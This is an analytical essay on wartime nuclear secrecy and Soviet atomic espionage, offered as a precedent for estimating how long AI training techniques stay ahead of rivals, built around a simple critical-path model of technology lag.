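# Nuclear and military technology secrecy as a precedent for the spread of AI techniques

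## What a technology lag is made of

Technology secrecy is the practice of keeping rivals from learning how to make something, most often a weapon. The best-known case is the American atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, guarded its methods closely, but the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb four years after the first American one. Companies that build artificial intelligence now hold similar secrets. Part of what makes one AI system better than another is its *training techniques*, the methods and design know-how that a competitor could also use if it learned them. How much a company or government should spend on guarding these techniques depends on how long rivals would take to catch up anyway, and on what would cause the delay.

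A *lag* is the time between one party achieving something and a rival achieving the same thing. Past lags vary widely. The United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945, according to OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union followed about four years later, on 29 August 1949; Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, documents how American scientists and intelligence officers found out. The lag was longer for stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard for radar to detect. The American F-117 first flew on 18 June 1981, according to Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)*. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, first flew twenty-nine and a half years later, on 11 January 2011, which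 the journalist Liu describes as a shock to a world that had no warning of it. In AI, the research organisation Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

The ratios are only rough. The F-117 was a subsonic attack aircraft and the J-20 is a supersonic fighter, so the Chinese engineers were attempting something harder than copying the 1981 aircraft. The AI figure compares downloadable models with closed ones, which is only roughly a comparison of followers with leaders, and it depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone, and the analysis *How far behind are open models?* puts it at eight to ten months on tests whose questions are not public. But even ten months is about a fifth of the time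 the Soviet Union needed for the bomb.

### Idea, skill and means

A rival who is behind may lack the idea, the skill or the means. The idea is knowing what to build and why it should work. Skill is the ability to make it work, which includes choosing materials and tolerances, tracing faults, and judging which of several approaches deserves another month of work. The means are the resources production needs, such as factories, machines, raw materials and money. How a bomb works shows why it is misleading to speak of "the secret of the bomb", as if the idea were what mattered.

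A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Materials that can sustain this reaction are called fissile, and a *critical mass* is the amount at which each fission causes, on average, one more. The bomb has to bring a critical mass together very fast, because it fizzles if the chain reaction starts too early. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Science Behind the Atom Bomb* (2014) describes the two designs that the Manhattan Project used. The gun design, dropped on Hiroshima, fired one piece of uranium-235 at another. The implosion design, tested at Trinity and dropped on Nagasaki, surrounded a plutonium core with conventional explosives, whose shock wave squeezed the core until it was dense enough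 to become critical.

Very little of the idea behind the atomic bomb was secret. Niels Bohr announced the discovery of fission in January 1939, before the war in Europe began, according to the American Physical Society's *July 16, 1945*. The skill had to be developed, and Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, spent about 28 months on the two bomb designs, according to Whitacre (2020) in *The Road to Trinity*. The means were even harder to obtain, because only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest is so similar chemically that ordinary methods cannot separate the two. By July 1945 the whole project had produced enough weapons-grade uranium for only one bomb, according to OSTI. The laboratory shipped that bomb to the Pacific without a full test, partly because its staff trusted the gun design and partly because they had no spare.

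A large AI model, by contrast, is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the weights. They first gather and clean huge amounts of text, images or other data. In *pre-training*, they run the data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and requires the processing power, called *compute*, of tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model with broad knowledge. In *post-training*, developers refine that model by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but much more labour. The result is a file of numbers, the model weights,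 and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

Here too the idea is largely public. Most leading models use the same network design, the transformer, and the general recipe is in textbooks. The means are chips, data and money. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The training techniques that companies guard are mostly a matter of skill, such as knowing how to filter the data, which tasks to reward, and what to try when a run goes wrong. Outsiders know little about how the most advanced models are developed, so the size of this part is hard to judge. It is probably growing, because since January 2025 improvements have come more from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

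Skill comes in two forms, which spread very differently. *Explicit knowledge* is what people can write down, store and copy, such as a blueprint or a line of code. *Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. A thief can steal explicit knowledge in an afternoon. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by the political scientists Gilli and Gilli (2019), cites research on industry in which very advanced companies failed to reproduce an innovation even with the original blueprints.

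### Catching up in performance and catching up in method

"The same thing" in the definition of a lag can mean the same performance or the same method. A *capability lag* is the time until a rival's system performs as well as the leader's did, whatever method the rival used. A *technique lag* is the time until a rival can use a particular method that the leader found first. For the atomic bomb the two lags coincide, because the first Soviet device copied the American implosion design.

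In AI, either the technique lag or the capability lag can be the longer one. A rival can match a model's performance without knowing the method behind it, for example through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they need not know how the stronger model got its abilities. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot put anyone in the lead by itself. Conversely, a laboratory may understand a technique well but lack the compute to get much out of it, so that its technique lag is short and its capability lag is long.

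Epoch AI's four-month figure is a capability lag. It does not directly measure the technique lag, which is how long a single technique stays with its inventor. Secrecy about methods affects the technique lag, but it holds back a rival's performance only to the extent that the rival has no other way to reach the same performance.

### A simple model

The pieces fit into one line:

**lag = start delay + the longer of (learning time, building time) + working-up time**

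The start delay runs from the leader's success to when the rival starts serious work. It is negative if the rival was already at work, as Soviet physicists were in 1945 and as competing AI companies almost always are. Learning time is how long the rival's people take to acquire the idea and the skill through research, reading, hiring or theft. Building time is how long they take to put the means in place. Working-up time covers the tests, failures and repairs between having everything required and having something that works.

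The lag includes only the longer of the learning and building times because a rival can do both at once. Physicists can study bomb design while miners dig for uranium. In project management, the *critical path* is the chain of tasks that sets the earliest finishing date. Speeding up a task off that path saves no time, and slowing it down delays the finish only if it becomes the slowest part.

That has a blunt consequence for secrecy. Take a rival who starts at once, needs 24 months to learn and 36 to build, and then 6 to get the thing working (the numbers are invented). The lag is 42 months. Now let secrecy add 10 months to the learning. The lag is still 42 months, because the rival's scientists finish at month 34 and wait for the factory. If secrecy adds 18 months, learning takes 42, building is no longer the slowest part, and the lag grows to 48. Eighteen months of added difficulty have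 bought six. In general, with learning time *L*, building time *B* no shorter than *L*, and a delay *x* to learning,

added lag = max(0, *x* − (*B* − *L*)).

Only where learning is already the slowest part does every month of secrecy lengthen the lag by a month.

The same arithmetic limits how much time a rival can save through theft. In the example, a spy who delivered every blueprint on the first day would save the rival nothing. If the numbers were swapped, so that learning took 36 months and building 24, stolen plans that cut the learning to 10 months would save 12 months rather than 26, because building would still take 24. The arithmetic also limits what a leader gains by combining secrecy with controls on materials or chips. The rival waits for the longer of the two delays rather than their sum, and a leader who slows the building gives the rival's researchers more time to work out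 the secrets.

People often explain a technology lag without separating it into its parts. When news of the Soviet atomic test broke in 1949, experts had been expecting a Soviet bomb around 1952. According to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999), the early date seemed to mean either that the Soviets were much cleverer than Americans had thought or that they had spies in American laboratories. Both explanations are about learning, but an earlier start or a faster build-up of mines and reactors could also have brought the date forward. Spying would have done so only if the Soviet programme was being held up by learning rather than building.

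Gilli and Gilli use a similar pair of conditions. They argue that imitation beats innovation when the industrial base it requires is easy to develop or acquire and when the leader's know-how spreads easily. These conditions correspond to a short building time and a short learning time. In the decades around 1900, know-how spread well enough that an imitator's main problem was raising the capital for production. Japan's navy in 1905 consisted mostly of British-built warships. Japan bought foreign examples, analysed them exhaustively and improved on them, and by 1912–13 it was commissioning two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Tighter secrecy about hull design probably wouldn't have helped Britain much, since Japan could simply order the ships. Gilli and Gilli hold that complexity has since made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of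 components in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now, and each added part can interfere with the others.

Secrecy can also affect the other terms. A leader who hides a project's existence may delay the rival's start, and each month of delay adds a month to the lag, whatever happens afterwards. Hiding test results may lengthen the working-up time. Both differ from hiding a method, and a leader can easily succeed at one and fail at another. The explosion over Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible, but it did not reveal the engineering details.

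### What the model leaves out

Learning and building overlap, and each feeds the other. The Manhattan Project's scientists at first hoped to use plutonium in a gun design, and the early samples from Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley gave them no reason to drop the plan. But plutonium from reactors was less pure and contained traces of plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously so often that a gun could not have brought two pieces together in time. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, this forced the project to turn to implosion. The designers could not have learned about this impurity in a library, and found out about it because the project had built reactors.

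In the extreme case, nobody can learn anything until the plant is built, so the total time is the building time plus the learning time. Most real projects take somewhere between the longer of the two and their sum. This qualifies the result about secrecy, because secrecy about anything that must be learned after the plant is built delays a rival even if construction takes longer than learning. Tacit knowledge is the most likely example, since people acquire so much of it by running the equipment.

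A rival can also shorten some of these times by spending more money. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, did not know which method of separating uranium would work, so he had four investigated at once. That cost far more than pursuing the best guess, but it removed the risk of losing a year or two to a wrong choice. A rival who learns from a leak which method succeeded can skip the other three, which saves money as well as time.

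Finally, the formula describes a single achievement, whereas AI developers are trying to catch a leader that keeps improving. A follower that needs four months to match each advance stays four months behind. The resulting gap in capability depends on how much the leader improves in that time. Over the first five months of 2026, the average gap between the best closed and best open-weight models on Epoch AI's index was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5.

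## How the Soviet Union built its first bomb

In June 1945, according to the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb he was helping to design at Los Alamos. This was about a month before the Trinity test, so the Soviet Union had the design almost as soon as the United States did, but it didn't explode its copy until August 1949. It spent most of those four years finding and purifying uranium and building the plants that turned it into plutonium.

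### What the spies delivered

The Soviet Union learned of the Allied work early but did almost nothing with the knowledge for about a year. In July 1941 a group of British physicists, the MAUD committee, reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium (uranium consisting mostly of uranium-235) would make a bomb, and that Britain could produce it in two or three years. The Soviet Union had the report by October. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) identifies the source as John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge graduates who spied for Moscow. But the German army was advancing on the capital, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the report in late 1942 and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

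The physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet project.

By July 1943 Kurchatov had analysed 237 intelligence reports on the American work, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a history based mainly on Russian publications of the 1990s. Fifty-five dealt with the chemistry of uranium, 29 with graphite reactors, and 29 with gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pushing it as a gas through very fine pores that the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. Only ten dealt with developing a uranium-235 bomb. Much of this material may have come through Britain. The historian John Earl Haynes calls 1941 to 1943 barren years for the KGB in the United States (*John Earl Haynes's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear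 Science & History, 2017).

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a Communist, had arrived with the British delegation and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. In the extract from his 1950 confession in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that at first he had meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was going on. He ended up giving them a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995).

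He also told them about spontaneous fission in plutonium, the problem that had forced Los Alamos to give up the gun design. Holloway points out that this was new to Soviet scientists because they had no plutonium to study. A spy could explain in a few sentences what the Americans had needed a reactor to discover.

Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, approached Soviet intelligence himself while on leave from Los Alamos in the autumn of 1944. He supplied a second account of the implosion design and information on how to enrich uranium. Russell McNutt, an engineer at the contractor Kellex, was on the team that designed the huge diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and he passed plant designs to the Soviets. George Koval, whom Soviet military intelligence had trained, had the luck to be drafted into the US Army and posted to Oak Ridge as a radiation-safety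 technician. Haynes and his co-authors estimate that spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project.

### What the United States published

Within days of the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* by the physicist Henry Smyth, which became known as the Smyth Report. Scientists wanted citizens to have the facts. General Groves thought newspapers would soon work out the general picture anyway, and he wanted an official text to set the limit of what anyone could say. His critics replied that the general picture was the valuable part, since anyone who started building a bomb would eventually discover the details.

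The report described the scale of the effort and the production methods that had worked. Soviet managers had a Russian translation by the end of 1945, and Shamberg attributes their choice of gaseous diffusion as the main enrichment method to the report. It also served as a primer for the thousands of engineers the programme was drafting, few of whom could have seen a stolen document.

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* explains that Smyth concentrated on physics and largely left out the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. He also left out implosion. According to a reader's letter in the same magazine, University of Pennsylvania physicists wrote a book on the physics behind Smyth's report, but security concerns delayed it from 1946 to 1948, and officials persuaded the physicists to drop their discussion of implosion. The Soviet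 Union had already obtained the implosion design in 1945.

One deletion probably did more harm than good. The first printing of the Smyth Report mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Some products of fission absorb neutrons and can choke the chain reaction. The Princeton University Press edition, published a few weeks later, omitted the sentence about Hanford. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version includes the sentence. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that a Soviet specialist had studied the two editions closely enough to notice the deletion.

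### Using secrets that nobody could mention

Kurchatov read the intelligence alone at first and could later share parts of it with a handful of people. He could not tell colleagues that the Americans had tried a method and found that it worked. Instead he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues then did their own work on them. He acquired a great reputation for intuition. Some scientists supposed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem. Most of the scientists learned about the intelligence only around 1990.

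Carnegie Quarterly quotes a letter in which Kurchatov told Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials overseeing the project, that espionage had allowed his scientists "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". But they still had to check whatever they meant to use. Beria suspected that the enemy was luring the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on a dead end, and Kurchatov too worried about planted material. Hall's account helped because it was a second, independent source for the implosion design, but it couldn't settle the matter. The people responsible had strong reasons to want certainty. A story went round the project that Beria had a list of who would be executed and who would be imprisoned if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story captures how the scientists understood their position.

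Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, ran a large programme of experiments and calculations before he trusted Fuchs's description. His team settled the mass of the plutonium charge only in July 1948. Shamberg writes that the designers had stolen data on the nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it, and that they had to design the explosive lenses themselves. These are the shaped blocks that focus the shock wave onto the core. Shamberg's account is hard to fully reconcile with the claim that Fuchs gave away the implosion method. Perhaps he supplied the principle and the dimensions but not everything needed to make the firing system work.

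Soviet secrecy added to the work. Most designers had only general instructions from Khariton and did not know that a tested American version existed. They had to justify each choice of component from scratch, and so rediscovered some of what Soviet spies had already stolen.

The Soviets could also have built a bomb without the American design, but it would have taken longer. Khariton told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design but chose to build the American one first because it knew that one would work. The Soviet design, tested in 1951, weighed about half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful.

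### How the four years were spent

Before Hiroshima the Soviet project was small. Stalin approved research in September 1942, and a decree of February 1943 gave Kurchatov a laboratory in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2. By April 1944 it had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Holloway estimates that at most about a thousand people were working on the whole project in early 1945. In May, shortly before intelligence reports gave them the approximate date of the American test, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only another 400 people for the laboratory.

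On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a committee with power over every ministry. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The dates in the table below come mostly from Shamberg, and the last column is an inference from them.

| Period | What happened | What held up the rest |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 to February 1943 | The MAUD report reaches Moscow; Stalin approves research; Kurchatov takes charge | The decision to start |
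| February 1943 to August 1945 | Laboratory No. 2 grows slowly; Fuchs describes the implosion bomb | Low priority, which left the project short of staff and uranium |
| August 1945 to December 1946 | The crash programme begins; a weapons laboratory opens at Sarov; the first experimental reactor starts on 25 December 1946 | Pure uranium |
| January 1947 to June 1948 | Workers build the plutonium complex in the Urals; the production reactor reaches full power on 22 June 1948 | Construction of the production reactor |
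| June 1948 to August 1949 | The reactor breaks down and restarts; chemists extract plutonium; the bomb explodes on 29 August 1949 | Plutonium |

The project first needed uranium to fuel a reactor. In a reactor, neutrons from splitting uranium-235 strike the much more common uranium-238 and turn some of it into plutonium. Kurchatov had chosen this route to a bomb by March 1943, and his small experimental reactor needed about 50 tons of pure uranium. The government had ordered a mine in Central Asia to produce four tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate, filling the reactor would have taken more than twelve years. In April 1945 the mines employed 565 people, and donkeys and occasionally camels carried the ore along paths in the Pamir mountains.

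The Manhattan Project never faced this problem on a similar scale, because it could draw on ore from the Belgian Congo. Groves tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. American troops removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet control, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

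Uranium found in Germany got the first Soviet reactor going. In May 1945 Khariton went there with a search party, which found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. He later recalled that Kurchatov thought this had saved a year on the reactor. The Soviet Union also took some 200 German specialists. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, helped a factory near Moscow turn the oxide into pure metal and was the only German made a Hero of Socialist Labour for work on the bomb.

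The programme needed mines to supply uranium for its production reactors. It found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany in 1946 and took more ore from Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. According to Shamberg, these countries supplied 209 tons of uranium in 1947, while the Central Asian mines supplied 66 tons. By 1949 the figures were 978 and 200 tons. The Soviet ore was very poor. In 1947 the Central Asian plants processed 176,600 tons of it and extracted an average of less than 400 grams of uranium per ton. According to official figures cited by Holloway, the programme employed more than 600,000 people in 1951, about half of them searching for or mining uranium.

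The experimental reactor, loaded with 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite to slow the neutrons, sustained its first chain reaction on 25 December 1946, four years after Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did the same in December 1942. The Soviet programme was still four years behind when its first bomb exploded. The Americans had taken about 31 months to get from first reactor to first explosion, and the Soviet Union took 32, even though it had the American design. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the Soviet Union was a much poorer country and had just lost some 27 million people. But it does show that almost all of the lag arose before the first reactor, from the late start and the search for uranium.

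Kurchatov had the production reactor designed in parallel, starting in March 1946. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built it and the surrounding complex near Chelyabinsk in 1947 and 1948. Ore supply was probably no longer the slowest step by then, because the mines had delivered at least 335 tons of uranium by the end of 1947. The reactor reached full power in June 1948 and then broke down repeatedly. Holloway remembers a stoppage of a year, but Shamberg dates it from January to the end of March 1949, which fits better with a test that August.

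Chemists then had to extract the plutonium, which made up about 0.01 per cent of the uranium that came out of the reactor. A bomb needed roughly five kilograms, so they had to dissolve about 50 tons of intensely radioactive metal. By Shamberg's figures, each ton took 11.6 tons of nitric acid and 2,000 tons of cooling water. The chemical plant delivered its first product in February 1949, and in April metallurgists made the first piece of plutonium metal, which weighed 8.7 grams.

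Enrichment went worse, because machines broke down at the diffusion plant in the Urals and the gas decomposed before it reached the final stages. Beria gave the managers three months to fix the problems and hinted that they would go to prison if they failed. The plant still reached only 75 per cent uranium-235, when a bomb required 94 per cent. Holloway dates the first highly enriched uranium to 1951 and believes that the first Soviet bomb would have been the simpler gun type if the uranium had been ready sooner.

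The stolen plutonium design mattered so much to the Soviet Union because the country was short of good ore. The historian Michael Gordin argues that Soviet ore was adequate for breeding plutonium, whereas separating enough uranium-235 for a gun bomb would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium's advantage was that it was easier to separate, not that it required less uranium. Fifty tons of natural uranium contain about 350 kilograms of uranium-235, in principle enough for several gun bombs, but extracting it is difficult. Plutonium can be separated from uranium chemically because it is a different element, and a reactor can produce it from unenriched uranium. But plutonium does not work in a gun bomb, so without a working implosion design the Soviet Union could not have made a bomb from the plutonium its reactors produced.

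Khariton's design team was late as well. Stalin's government had asked for experimental bombs by September 1947, and in February 1948 it moved the deadline to March 1949. But the team's lateness probably did little to delay the bomb. The designers had solved their last problems by January 1949 and spent the following months on tests, while the plutonium hemispheres for the core were not ready until the beginning of August. The explosion that surprised Washington came about two years later than Kurchatov had first scheduled.

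Beria watched the test from the command post in Kazakhstan. Afterwards he sought out Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had attended the American tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946 as a Soviet observer, and asked him whether the explosion had looked like the American ones.

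## How much time espionage saved

Most historians who give a figure think that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to three years, although Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time. The archives cannot settle the matter, because every estimate compares the test of August 1949 with a hypothetical one. The answer also depends on what is removed from the history. The most useful comparison removes only the stolen documents, leaving Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and Stalin's order for a crash programme in place. Removing the published facts as well would give a larger number, but that number would combine the effects of espionage and public information.

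### The estimates

Other writers repeat David Holloway's estimate, but not consistently. On page 366 of *Stalin and the Bomb*, he wrote that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union "could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 even without intelligence". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes this passage and puts the saving at two to three years. Burr puts it at "a year or two", citing pages 222 and 223 of the same book. Both figures roughly fit Holloway's dates, which allow a saving of a little over one year to a little over three. A bomb in January 1951 would have come 16 months after the real one, and a bomb in December 1952 would have come 40 months after.

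Holloway's high opinion of Soviet physics keeps him from giving a higher estimate. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he described a calculation that Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich made in 1941, before any intelligence reached them. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had published in a Cambridge journal, and concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would form a critical mass. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch built on the same paper in the memorandum that led to the MAUD committee, so physicists in both countries had reached similar conclusions from an open source.

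In his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin points out that Soviet scientists checked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously that they may have gained no time overall, though he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), he estimated that about 1,000 pages of the stolen material were really pertinent, a tenth of the total that Haynes and his co-authors give. He argued that most of what the programme needed was in print, including how many plants to build and the order in which the processes ran. Groves had let the Smyth Report include whatever a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years. If he judged that correctly, the report may have saved the Soviet Union about as much time as most historians think the spies did. Gordin makes an exception for the news that plutonium would not work in a gun bomb, which he calls crucial.

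*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right for the fission bomb, since the Americans had exploded the design over Nagasaki and the Soviet scientists only had to establish that Fuchs had described it truthfully. But it isn't always right. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which were wrong, though the Americans didn't know that yet. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet physicists tried until early 1954 to make a workable weapon from them.

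The Soviet participants disagreed about how much espionage had helped. In the early 1990s Russian intelligence veterans claimed the bomb as their achievement, which infuriated the scientists. *Soviet scientists speak out*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a lecture in which Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected the idea that Soviet scientists deserved little credit and pointed to the work that Soviet nuclear physicists had done before 1941. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage helped the scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge". Both camps had reputations to protect. Most of the scientists were also poorly placed to judge how much espionage had helped, because Kurchatov had guided their work with intelligence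 that they didn't know existed. According to Holloway, Khariton knew about much of this intelligence but had not told them.

John Earl Haynes, who has written several books on Soviet spying with Harvey Klehr, makes the largest claim for espionage. He told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the spies had shown which methods worked and which did not, so the Soviet Union built its bomb with a fraction of the time, money and manpower that the Americans had needed. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. Holloway says that the Soviet programme, like the American one, pursued every path. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, whereas the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 at its peak. Mining accounts for much of the difference, but the Soviet effort was still not small.

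Haynes is more convincing when he says that historians don't know everything the spies took. Almost nothing has come out of the archives of Soviet military intelligence, and some code names in the decoded cables still haven't been matched to people. He and Klehr identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, some seventy years after the spying took place, and they still don't know exactly what Seborer handed over.

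### What the critical path allows

None of these estimates comes with a calculation. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid the work and because most of the labour of making a bomb goes into producing the fissile material. His second reason still makes it possible to set some limits. The Soviets needed both a design and a plutonium core, so stolen plans could bring the bomb forward only if the design would otherwise have been ready after the core.

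Suppose that producing the material for a bomb takes 48 months, and that designing the bomb takes 60 months without stolen plans but 30 with them. The bomb would be ready in month 60 without the plans and in month 48 with them, because the designers would finish in month 30 and then wait 18 months for the material. Espionage would therefore save 30 months on the design but only 12 on the bomb. The table varies the time needed for the design without stolen plans. All the figures are illustrative.

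| Months to design the bomb alone | Bomb ready without stolen plans | Bomb ready with stolen plans | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 72 | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| 84 | 84 | 48 | 36 |

The Soviet Union took about 48 months from August 1945 to get its plutonium. If the spies helped only with the design, Holloway's dates imply that Khariton's team would have needed 64 to 88 months to design a bomb on its own. Los Alamos spent about 28 months on two designs. A smaller team in a ruined country might well have taken two or three times as long, but that pace is surprisingly slow for physicists whom Holloway rates so highly.

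Khariton's designers solved their last problems about seven months before the plutonium core was ready, so up to seven months of any design time the spies saved may not have made the first Soviet test any earlier.

The design of a plutonium bomb depended on measurements of plutonium, so it couldn't proceed fully in parallel with production, as this arithmetic assumes. Without Fuchs and Hall, Soviet physicists would not have learned that plutonium fissions spontaneously until they had some to measure. They would have recognised the problem quickly, since Flerov and a colleague had discovered spontaneous fission in 1940, in uranium. But the chemical plant delivered its first plutonium only in February 1949. Los Alamos took about a year from abandoning the plutonium gun to testing an implosion bomb. At that pace, a Soviet team that started in February 1949 would have tested in February 1950,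 six months later than the actual test. At half that pace, the delay would have been 18 months. Small samples from the experimental reactor might have revealed the problem earlier and shortened the delay.

A gun bomb was an alternative to implosion. The Soviet Union had highly enriched uranium by 1951, and a gun bomb made from it would have needed no stolen design, although the enrichment plants had drawn on stolen information. So even if Khariton's team had failed completely at implosion, a bomb in 1951 or 1952 looks feasible. This rough reconstruction reaches Holloway's dates by a different method, and it makes a saving of much more than three years hard to believe.

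Espionage could also have sped up the production of fissile material, where every month saved would have mattered. The spies supplied a good deal of information on reactors and enrichment, but until the end of 1946 the reactor work was held up by a shortage of uranium, and spies could not supply the fifty tons Kurchatov needed. They could keep him from choosing the wrong kind of plant, which might have delayed him by a year or more. Gordin's "uncertainty" is probably the right word for this benefit. Because it consisted of avoiding a mistake, its size can't be measured from the dates.

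### The bomb the Soviets designed themselves

Khariton's team tested a bomb of its own design on 24 September 1951, 25 months after testing the copy. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts its yield at 38 kilotons. The first bomb yielded about 20 kilotons, according to Peierls in The New York Review of Books.

A programme without spies might have succeeded before September 1951, a date that falls inside Holloway's range and would put the saving at about two years. The team had spent much of the intervening time on the copy, and without that distraction it might have finished its own bomb earlier. It also aimed higher than a first bomb requires. Its weapon was lighter than the copy and had nearly double the yield, and designers in a hurry would have settled for less.

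Other considerations suggest a later date for a Soviet bomb built without espionage. By 1951 the team had already tested a bomb successfully and had working factories, and it had known since the war that plutonium required implosion. The 1951 bomb was a Soviet design, but it relied partly on stolen knowledge, so it is better evidence of the team's ability than of how long the work would have taken without spying. Still, people who could improve that much on the Nagasaki bomb within about two years of copying it would not have been stuck for a decade without the blueprint. The hydrogen bomb supports this, because Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues worked out the design for themselves. The United States tested a large hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its equivalent three years later.

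### Why the American forecasts don't settle it

American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb much later than 1949. In July 1948 the director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that the most probable date was mid-1953 and that mid-1950 was remotely possible. Burr's documents show that the agency's analysts still predicted mid-1953 on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it.

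The first Soviet atomic test came almost four years before the forecast date, but this gap is an unreliable measure of the time espionage saved. It is still some evidence, because Gordin notes that none of the forecasters explicitly allowed for Soviet spying, so their dates look like predictions for a world without it. However, forecasts can miss for many reasons, and factors other than the spying of Klaus Fuchs may explain part of the gap.

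The same calculation gives very different results with other forecasts. In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed that the Soviet Union might need two years, which would imply that espionage *delayed* the bomb by 20 months. The physicist Leo Szilard predicted six years in October 1945, and his colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted five in 1946. Both forecasts put the first Soviet bomb in 1951, a saving of about two years. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years, so by his estimate the spies saved 11 to 16 years.

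Groves was wrong mainly because he underestimated how much uranium could be found beyond the supply he had cornered, and because he judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal conditions, when Stalin was willing to deprive the rest of the economy to build the bomb. CIA agents had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were producing distilled calcium, which is used to make uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates failed to consider it. According to Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton blames the lack of a central organisation for atomic intelligence. Many forecasters also kept saying that a Soviet bomb was "five years" away as the years passed. All of these mistakes would have happened even if the Soviet Union had never recruited a spy.

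Even Kurchatov, who had the stolen material, missed by about two years in the other direction.

### What a year or two was worth

Groves would have thought a year or two mattered. Wellerstein explains that the better-informed generals wanted secrecy to raise the cost of building a bomb and to delay other countries, but never expected it to stop them permanently.

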